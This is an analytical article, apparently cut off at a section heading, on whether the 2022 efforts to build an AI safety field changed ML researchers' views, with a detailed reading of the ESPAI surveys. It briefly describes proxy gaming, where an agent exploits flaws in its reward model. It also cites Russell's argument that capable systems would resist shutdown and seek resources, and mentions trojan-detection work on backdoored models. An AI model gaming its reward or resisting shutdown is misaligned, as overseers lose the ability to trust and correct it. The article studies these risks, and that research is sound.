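# Did the 2022 efforts to change machine learning researchers' attitudes to AI safety work?

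## What the 2022 efforts tried to change

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers work in universities and companies and publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks from AI rather than to make AI more capable. Some of it concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. At the start of the 2020s, the people most worried about existential risk from AI were still a small community with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Most ML researchers did not belong to this community.

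In 2022 a group around Dan Hendrycks, then in the last year of a computer science doctorate at UC Berkeley, tried to close that gap. From about 2021 to early 2023 they and a few others wrote papers, ran workshops and courses, offered prizes and talked with researchers one to one to make safety a normal concern of the ML community. Deliberate work to bring people, money and standing into a research field is called field-building. The group was betting that it could win over the wider community, and that a community more interested in safety would make advanced AI safer. Nearly all the evidence gathered since then concerns whether the group could win over the community.

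### Why they wanted thousands of researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made the case for a large safety community and gave three reasons not to wait for others to take care of safety. Its four authors came from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI.

One argument was that safety work should start early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Solutions also need time to be tested. A flawed proof of the four colour theorem, a famous problem in mathematics, was accepted for years before anyone noticed the error.

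The 2022 efforts also argued that older safety engineering methods do not transfer to machine learning. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of ordinary code, but a trained network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. Large models also sometimes acquire abilities that their designers did not expect.

The last problem was competition. Boeing accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators usually write robust rules only after a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a strong research community would ease all three problems. It would build safety in while designs could still change, and make safe methods cheaper so that companies would be less tempted to skip them. Regulators could then demand more, because working solutions would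 already exist.

Much of this argument relies on analogies with other industries. These analogies are better evidence for starting early than for building a mass movement, because a few well-placed engineers might make the early decisions in any one system.

Commenting on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks wrote that the paper's research problems needed thousands of researchers and that over one third of the ML research community should work on safety. He also wanted the community to treat AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He reasoned that safe systems would come from the rapid build-up of many small improvements, which a handful of specialists on existential risk could not produce alone.

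Neither aim had a deadline, and whether the one-third aim is met depends heavily on what counts as safety. The paper defines safety broadly, as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This includes adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from causing a model to make errors. Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. A count that includes it would therefore start high, and could rise further if researchers merely relabelled work they were already doing.

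AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the main survey of opinion, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey defines AI safety research more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at minimising risks from AI rather than at improving its capabilities. A paper on image recognition in fog might count as safety research under the wider definition but not under ESPAI's.

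### Starting from problems that researchers already accepted

Hendrycks proposed to attract researchers with interesting problems and to reward safety work with prestige. He did not expect philosophical argument to bring them in. He thought that if the community would not deal with existing risks, it would be even harder to interest it in unfamiliar ones. He also told his own side to stop sneering at people who worked on near-term problems and to welcome strong researchers who had no interest in effective altruism.

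*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* followed this plan in its choice of topics. It sorted the work into four areas:

- robustness, which means building models that withstand attacks and unusual events;
- monitoring, which covers the detection of misuse, of anomalies and of abilities hidden inside a model;
- alignment, or making a model pursue what people actually value;
- external safety, which is the use of ML against dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

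Several of these topics had a long history in ordinary ML research, but connecting them to the risks that worried Hendrycks took a further step. Suppose that engineers train one network to score how well an AI agent serves human wishes, and then train the agent to earn the highest score it can. If the scoring network has any errors, the agent can score higher by exploiting them than by doing the task, which researchers call proxy gaming. These errors are like the weaknesses that attackers exploit in image classifiers, so work on adversarial robustness, which many researchers already respected, is also work on keeping a powerful agent's objective intact.

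The paper said little about the end of that chain. Hendrycks explained in the newsletter that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task) because it would alienate readers. They left existential risk implicit or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". In Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of online posts from 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, confirmed that much of an academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. This matters for judging results, because a researcher could read the paper, take up one of its problems and publish on it for years without meeting an argument about human extinction, let alone accepting one.

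The posts were for readers who already worried about existential risk, and they explained the social theory behind the paper. The theory centred on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how much weight a community gives to avoiding harm. Hendrycks and Woodside took the idea from research on accidents in complex systems, particularly the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who regards safety culture as the most important factor to fix. They said that the ML community's safety culture was poor, that many researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment, and that people who went straight to superintelligence hurt their social standing.

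Hendrycks and Woodside thought it unrealistic to try to make safety a norm at once. Field-builders first had to show what safety work looked like, with clear problems and numerical measures of progress, and then make the work easy to take up through funding, workshops and prizes. Researchers would also have to accept the arguments about risk. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that money alone does not persuade top researchers, but that an interesting problem may. They pointed out that Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern ML, kept university posts alongside their company jobs, and that Yoshua Bengio, a third, had stayed in academia altogether. They also thought that complaints about danger from people who had contributed little to the field would probably put top researchers off.

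Top researchers also mattered because experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming so expensive that a very small number of people would end up choosing the direction of that work. Hendrycks and Woodside believed that most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety, and they wanted to change that, in China as well as elsewhere. This aim doesn't fit neatly with the one-third aim, because the average view among thousands of conference authors could change a lot while the views of the few people running the largest projects did not, or the reverse.

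The posts also named two risks in the plan. The first was capabilities externalities, which are gains in general AI capability that come as a side effect of safety research. For example, training a model to understand the world better may make it less likely to cause accidents, but it also makes the model more capable at everything else. With thousands of people at work, such side effects could add up, so Hendrycks and Woodside asked researchers to measure them and keep them small. The second risk was that people who came for the interesting problems might follow those problems away from existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted funders and researchers who cared about existential risk to watch for this and keep the work relevant. This remedy returns much of the responsibility to the small core group that Hendrycks wanted to outgrow.

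One reader of the posts raised a harder problem. Companies and countries compete, and one that adopts a safety culture loses ground to a rival that spends everything on capability. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposes cheaper safety methods, which would narrow that disadvantage but might not remove it. The objection is a reason to doubt that even a large change in researchers' attitudes would settle how companies build AI.

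### What the group and its allies did

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, organised much of the activity. CAIS lists a workshop, competitions, courses, fellowships and a newsletter among its field-building projects.

The most visible event was the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced it as the first workshop at a top ML conference, to the organisers' knowledge, to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. It offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. The ML Safety Newsletter gave the deadline as 30 September 2022. A year earlier, Hendrycks and his co-authors had kept the subject out of sight to avoid losing readers, so paying researchers to write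 about it was a marked change of tactics. But the prizes make the resulting papers poor evidence of belief, since an author could write the required paragraphs for the money.

Two other conference projects stayed closer to established research. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS 2022, had to find trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular input. At ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference, CAIS offered three best-paper awards for work on robustness to unfamiliar kinds of attack. CAIS also promised at least $100,000, and up to $500,000, in *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* for proposals for benchmarks, the standard tests on which ML researchers compare their systems. The competition accepted entries until August 2023.

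Some of the 2022 efforts were courses for people earlier in their careers. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) announced a paid nine-week summer programme for undergraduates. Students began with public lectures on ML from MIT and other institutions and finished with Hendrycks's material on safety. On 6 August 2022 the organisers opened that material to everyone. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) presented it as a course for students who already knew some ML. Its designers noted that most existing introductions assumed a reader already open to the idea of existential risk. They did not want to assume that of ML researchers, so the lectures left existential risk to the last section, after robustness, monitoring and alignment. The final assignment encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves.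 Hendrycks also led a taught version, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, from 20 February to 21 April 2023.

Some of the activities did involve direct argument. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, presented the reasons for concern about advanced systems and recorded their responses. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 and found the other five through informal recommendations. After the first interviews, Gates warned fellow field-builders against imagining researchers as young and easily influenced. Gates thought that established scientists have well-developed views and that changing them takes real dialogue with each person.

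A competition that spring offered $20,000 for one-liners and short paragraphs that would persuade policymakers, technology executives or ML researchers that AI safety matters. It received more than 800 entries. One commenter objected that the organisers were paying for arguments designed to convince, and only on one side. The organisers had required that entries not mislead, which partly answers the objection. But a change of opinion brought about by slogans would still be weaker evidence of understanding than one that followed a course or a long conversation. In August 2022 CAIS offered a further $20,000 for longer explanations that the public could follow.

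The money came from funders concerned about existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,433,000 for CAIS to support a research fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. An FTX Future Fund regranting programme funded the two competitions for arguments and explanations.

A summer school, a workshop and 97 interviews could directly reach only a small part of the ML community, less than a third. Hendrycks and Woodside expected the projects' influence to spread indirectly, through prestige, well-defined problems and the example of respected colleagues. If opinion across the whole community changed quickly, either this indirect spread worked very well or something else was responsible.

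### Opinions, topics and working practice

The efforts could have changed researchers' views about risk, their choice of projects, and laboratories' practices, but success with one does not guarantee success with the others. Researchers may come to think existential risk is more likely and still carry on with the same projects. They may move into robustness because the field offers prizes and open problems, without changing their views. A laboratory may start testing its models for dangerous abilities because a customer or regulator asks it to.

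| What could change | What a change would look like | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Researchers judge the risks to be greater, or want more effort to go into safety | ESPAI and other surveys, interviews, trials of persuasion, signatures on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk |
| Choice of research topic | A larger share of researchers work on safety problems | Counts of safety papers at major venues, later careers of people who took safety training |
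| Working practice | Researchers check their own work for hazards, whatever its topic | Whether papers, laboratories and conferences follow the practices that the field-builders asked for |

Major venues here are the leading ML and AI conferences and journals, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR.

Hendrycks's one-third target concerns research topics. His other stated aim, the comparison with nuclear plants, is more about practice, because nuclear staff follow procedures regardless of how great they personally think the danger is. Neither aim requires researchers to hold a particular view about extinction. ESPAI measures opinions, but it is the only one of these sources that asked ML researchers the same questions both around the start of the efforts and after them. The dates below show when its surveys took place relative to the efforts and the larger events of the period.

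| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* |
| February–March 2022 | Gates interviews 97 AI researchers |
| Spring 2022 | Hendrycks and Woodside begin the Pragmatic AI Safety posts; on 4 May the ML Safety Scholars programme opens for applications |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | AI Impacts runs ESPAI 2022 |
| 6 August 2022 | Introduction to ML Safety becomes available to the public |
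| 30 September 2022 | Submissions close for the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February–April 2023 | Hendrycks leads the taught version of the course |
| March 2023 | An open letter (the "pause letter") calls on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months |
| May 2023 | CAIS publishes the Statement on AI Risk |
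| 5–24 October 2023 | AI Impacts runs ESPAI 2023 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts runs ESPAI 2024 |

ESPAI 2022 is close to a baseline for opinion because AI Impacts ran it just as the efforts were getting under way. It is imperfect because *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had been circulating since the previous year, Gates had finished the interviews, and the first Pragmatic AI Safety posts had appeared. But 97 interviews cannot have shifted the average opinion of thousands of people by much, the posts were written for readers who were already concerned, and the public course and the NeurIPS workshop were still to come. The 2016 survey measured opinion well before any of this, so a trend already under way in 2022 should be visible.

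ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round puts the same questions to a new sample, whereas a panel returns to the same people. ESPAI can show that the average answer has moved, but not whether individuals changed their minds or newcomers with different views joined the field. This is a serious limitation because the field was growing quickly.

Finding the cause of a shift is even harder, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the 2022 efforts. The sixteen months between the start of ESPAI 2022 and the start of ESPAI 2023 included the public course, the workshop and the taught classes, but also the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. These do not divide neatly into field-building and outside events. CAIS counts the Statement among its past field-building projects, alongside the NeurIPS workshop, but the Statement's list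 of signatures is also one of the main pieces of evidence that opinion had changed.

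## The repeated survey of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times and kept nearly all the questions the same. They cover when machines might outperform people, what would follow, and how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The question about safety research is the most relevant to the 2022 efforts. The share of respondents who wanted more of it rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and by another three or four points over the next two rounds.

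### How AI Impacts ran the four rounds

In each round AI Impacts emailed researchers who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 AI Impacts added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, and got almost four times as many respondents as in 2022.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. It then ran a trial, offering payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. About 1,600 emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

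The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts kept the description vague so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

AI Impacts showed most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them. This let it cover more subjects in a short survey and try several wordings of the same question, but each of these questions got far fewer answers than the survey had respondents. The question about safety research got 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

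The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 numbers below come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that reported the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

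| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Six | Six |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | Above 15% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research "more" or "much more" | 49% | 68% or 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
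| Median probability that its long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (general wording) | – | At least 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Would feel most optimistic with faster / slower AI progress | – | – | 38% / 35% | 34% / 34% |

A dash marks a missing figure. Where the table gives two values for 2022, the published accounts differ. For the safety question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the peer-reviewed report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives 68%, while other accounts of the 2022 round give 69%. For the date of high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explained in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* that small changes to the code and data cleaning had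 since moved it to 2060. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

### Support for safety research rose before 2022

In the safety question, AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, and offers five answers from "much less" to "much more". Its examples of safety research include making algorithms easier to interpret for the sake of safety, proving mathematically that an AI system meets its specification, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no difference to the results. That year 34% chose "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same" and 8% one of the two lower answers.

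A researcher could therefore choose "more" because they wanted better interpretability tools or fairer models, without worrying about extinction. They could also want society to do more safety research without intending to do any themselves. The question measures general goodwill towards safety work, which is less than Hendrycks aimed for. He wanted a third of the community to work on safety and a culture as careful as that of nuclear engineers.

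Most of the growth in this goodwill came too early for the 2022 efforts to have caused it. The share had reached 68% or 69% by the summer of 2022, before the public course and the NeurIPS workshop. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, reported that 68% of the ML researchers they surveyed in 2019 wanted the field to prioritise AI safety more than it did. Their sample consisted of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, so it resembled the early ESPAI samples. But they described safety more broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few researchers would oppose those aims, so the 68% is probably a little high by ESPAI's standard. It still suggests that much of the rise since 2016 had happened before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written.

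After the summer of 2022 the figure barely moved. A one-point rise from 69% to 70% could easily be chance, and the number of answers shows how much chance could account for. The variance of a percentage from a random sample is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people who answered. For the difference between two samples, the variances add up:

- for 2022, 0.69 × 0.31 / 263 = 0.00081;
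- for 2023, 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329 = 0.00016;
- the sum is 0.00097, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. If sampling error was the only source of error, the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7. Using 68% for 2022 raises both ends of that range by about a point. The same calculation for 2016 to 2022 gives a rise of between 11 and 29 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

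Most of the uncertainty comes from the small 2022 sample of 263 answers. ESPAI could easily have missed a rise of four or five points in the year of the course, the workshop and ChatGPT, but it would probably have detected a second jump like the one before 2022. The rise from 70% to 72% in 2024 is no more informative, because the margin of error on that change would be more than three points even if all 1,580 respondents had answered the question.

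The steady 70% also needs careful reading because "more than now" is relative, and "now" changed between rounds. A researcher who thinks that 10% of AI research effort should go to safety will answer "more" if they believe the current share is 2%, and will still answer "more" when it reaches 6%, although most of what they wanted has happened. If safety work grew quickly after 2022, a steady 70% could mean that respondents wanted more of it than before. But if companies expanded other AI work faster than safety work, a researcher who thought the balance was right in 2022 could answer "more" in 2024 without having changed their mind. The survey cannot separate these cases because AI Impacts did not ask respondents how much safety research they thought was being done or how much they wanted.

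### Researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner

Forecasts of progress changed far more after 2022 than answers about safety did. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone deploys the machines, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

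This date moved by a year or two between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047, and another five years earlier in 2024. Measured from the time of each survey, the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Grace and colleagues tested the 2022–2023 change among the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and found that a change this large was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

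The dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asks. In 2023 half of the respondents gave the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The others gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Some respondents were instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, not every task. The two questions should amount to nearly the same thing, but the 50% date for occupations was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, more than half a century later than the date for tasks in both rounds.

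That is a good reason not to rely on any one date, but it affects the trend less, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

This large change in ML researchers' expectations about AI's progress shows that ESPAI can detect a quick change in their opinions. That makes it more informative that the share who wanted more safety research stayed about the same.

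### Estimates of catastrophe moved in different directions

ESPAI asks about very bad outcomes in two main ways. In the older version, respondents divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reported a median of 5% for the worst outcome. The median was also 5% in 2022 and 2023.

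A median depends only on the middle respondent, however, and other parts of the distribution did shift. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The sampling margin on that ten-point fall is about 4.5 points, based on 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the fall was probably real, at least among the kinds of people who answered. On this measure, concern decreased during the months when field-builders were running their courses and workshop and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

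The average probability that researchers gave to extreme outcomes, both good and bad, fell slightly between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Part of the change was therefore a shift towards less extreme outcomes, not simply a decline in worry. Optimism had fallen more between 2016 and 2022, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome dropped from 20% to 10%. It was still 10% in 2023.

The newer questions ask directly about extinction. Each respondent gets one of three versions:

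| Version | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents' median and mean estimates for it were nevertheless higher, probably because a specific story is easier to imagine. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 2023 answers to the general version and found that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but there was very little agreement among respondents.

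In 2024 the median for the general version doubled from 5% to 10%. Opinion changed much less than this suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median is seldom between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version gave at least 10%, so another three or four in every hundred were enough to raise the median to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half of the 2024 respondents got this version, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as those Kauk analysed, the margin of error on that rise is about two percentage points, roughly the size of the rise itself.

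Combining all three versions gives firmer evidence of a small increase. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any version gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023, weighting each version by its number of answers. The sampling margin on this difference is around three points, so concern probably grew a little among respondents between October 2023 and December 2024. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same period, and a change in who answered could produce a difference of that size.

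### What kind of safety researchers wanted

Several other questions, some of them about the alignment problem, may help explain why 70% of respondents want more safety research. AI Impacts shows respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. Russell argues that a system pursuing an objective may push everything left out of that objective to extreme values, and some of those things may matter to people. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He adds that a sufficiently capable system would also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would help it do its task.

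In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. A majority, 57%, thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% considered it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 39% considered it equally valuable and 30% less valuable. This is the closest ESPAI comes to asking about the choice of research topic. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. They also found that respondents had come to see the problem as more important, more urgent and harder since 2016, so this change too was largely in place before the 2022 efforts.

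Respondents worried more about what people might do with AI than about AI systems with the wrong goals. In 2023, 86% thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Between 71% and 73% said so of dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and worsening inequality. The 2024 figures were similar. That year, only 43% and 46% had this level of concern about the two scenarios involving powerful AI with badly set goals, the risks that most worried the people behind the 2022 efforts. Many respondents who want more safety research may mainly want work on misinformation and misuse.

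AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in 2023, 55% did. These results show no sharp change, but they are weak evidence about whether safety had become respectable inside the field, because respondents may have had the general public in mind more than their colleagues.

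Wanting more safety research is different from wanting to slow AI down, as answers to the question about pace show. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic for humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. By the end of 2024, slower and faster progress each had 34%, and the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. The 2023 survey took place seven months after the pause letter, and there is no earlier figure to show whether the letter had any effect.

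AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers run from "very little", for people who cannot remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for those with a particular interest. This rough measure of exposure would be useful for judging the 2022 efforts, because successful outreach should increase the number of people who have at least read about the risks. In 2023, 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive. But Grace and colleagues use these answers mainly to check for bias and do not compare them across rounds, so their analysis does not show whether exposure grew. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This may be because learning about the arguments worried them, or because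 people who were already worried read more.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

Between 83% and 90% of the people contacted in the last three rounds did not reply. The most common objection to ESPAI is non-response bias. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts has ties to the movement that was promoting AI safety, and readers could suspect that these ties affect who takes part. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded CAIS. Grace and colleagues thank both Hendrycks and Gates for their help. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 results alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI. It reported critics' view that speculation about the distant future distracts from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and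 the loss of privacy.

In October 2025 Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little to gain by pleasing a funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. Critics had also objected to the survey's emphasis on extinction, but half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of it.

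On non-response, she replied that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey sent to about 20,000 specialists, and that a later UCL-led survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. She also pointed out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that hardly anyone left when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 continued to the end. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely to have taken part because of strong feelings about AI risk. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

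This last check is the most convincing part of the reply, but it applies to the extinction questions, not the one about safety research. A rough equivalent for that question is to assume that all of the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject wanted more safety research. Removing them would reduce the 2023 figure from 70% to 67%, so a small group of committed people cannot account for the result.

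A weaker bias across the whole sample would matter more. If researchers who wanted more safety research were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure for 2023 would be about 54%. With the same bias in 2016, that year's true figure would be about 32% rather than 49%. Both survey figures would be much too high, but the rise between the two rounds would still be a little over 20 points.

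So the trend is more reliable than the levels as long as the bias stayed constant, but it may not have. Grace acknowledges that people in the AI safety community often know about the survey and are keen to take part, and that a few wrote in to check that colleagues had been invited. As the survey became better known and the response rate fell, such people may have become a larger share of respondents. The later figures would then be too high, and the true rise since 2022 would be even smaller than the small one the survey measured.

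Dropout could create a bias in the opposite direction. Grace's point about people staying to the end holds for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. If less concerned respondents were more likely to quit, the 2022 figure is too high and support grew more afterwards than it seems. AI Impacts has not shown that this happened, but the possibility matters because the 2022 round is the baseline for judging the 2022 efforts. That round also had the fewest answers since 2016 and the most people who did not finish.

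One commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum thread about the 2023 results, estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments to respondents. They proposed instead inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each $100, which might cost less and persuade a larger proportion to reply. This seems a good trade for the main questions. Sampling error is already small with more than a thousand answers, and a higher response rate would address the survey's main weakness. But some questions go to only a small fraction of respondents, and a smaller sample would leave these with very few answers.

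### Whether the rounds are comparable

The survey expanded from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, the period that matters most for judging the 2022 efforts. Researchers who publish at AAAI or IJCAI might think differently from those who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at one of the original two venues. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, which largely resolves the concern. A smaller concern is the clean-up in 2024, when AI Impacts removed 472 responses, 23% of the total, from people it should not have invited. If earlier rounds contained similar mistakes that nobody removed, the 2024 sample would differ from them slightly for that reason alone.

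The survey's thin coverage of the companies that build the most advanced AI is harder to fix. AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and these companies now publish less at the six venues. According to the 2024 report, their researchers are probably underrepresented and the sample does not represent the whole AI industry. AI Impacts responds that, in the 2023 data, the median estimate of existential risk was at least 5% among respondents in industry as well as those in universities. But "industry" includes thousands of people who have nothing to do with the largest models. Hendrycks and Woodside expected a very small number of people to choose the direction of the most advanced work, and ESPAI provides very little information about those people.

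The survey does include the other kind of top researcher, the one with a large scientific reputation. Hendrycks and Woodside believed in 2022 that most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety. In the 2023 round, the most cited respondents were about as worried as respondents overall. Among those with more than 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. But researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so those who answered may be less typical of their peers than the rest of the sample.

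Finally, each round drew a fresh sample, so newcomers to the field may account for some of the change. The 2023 data suggest that newcomers were more worried than other researchers. In that round, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54.4% of those who had been in their field for at least five years and 48.0% of those with at least 20 years. The share among those with less than five years must therefore have been above 57.8%.

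Differences of this size cannot explain the whole rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022. If newcomers were ten points more favourable to safety than established researchers, and their share of the field grew by 50 percentage points, the average would rise by only five points. The other 15 points of a 20-point rise would have to come from people changing their minds, or from newcomers who differed from established researchers far more on this question than on the one about bad outcomes.

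Surveying the same people repeatedly would show how much of the change came from individuals changing their minds and how much from different people answering. Some researchers have presumably answered ESPAI more than once, but the main text of Grace and colleagues' journal report compares whole samples and gives no separate results for them.

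## Other surveys and interviews since 2022

Since 2022, several other teams have asked AI researchers about risk, using different samples and questions. Their results mostly agree with ESPAI's about which risks worry researchers most. The results are much less useful for measuring change, because nearly all the teams asked their questions only once. Two earlier surveys give some idea of what researchers thought before most of the 2022 efforts.

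### What researchers thought in 2019 and early 2022

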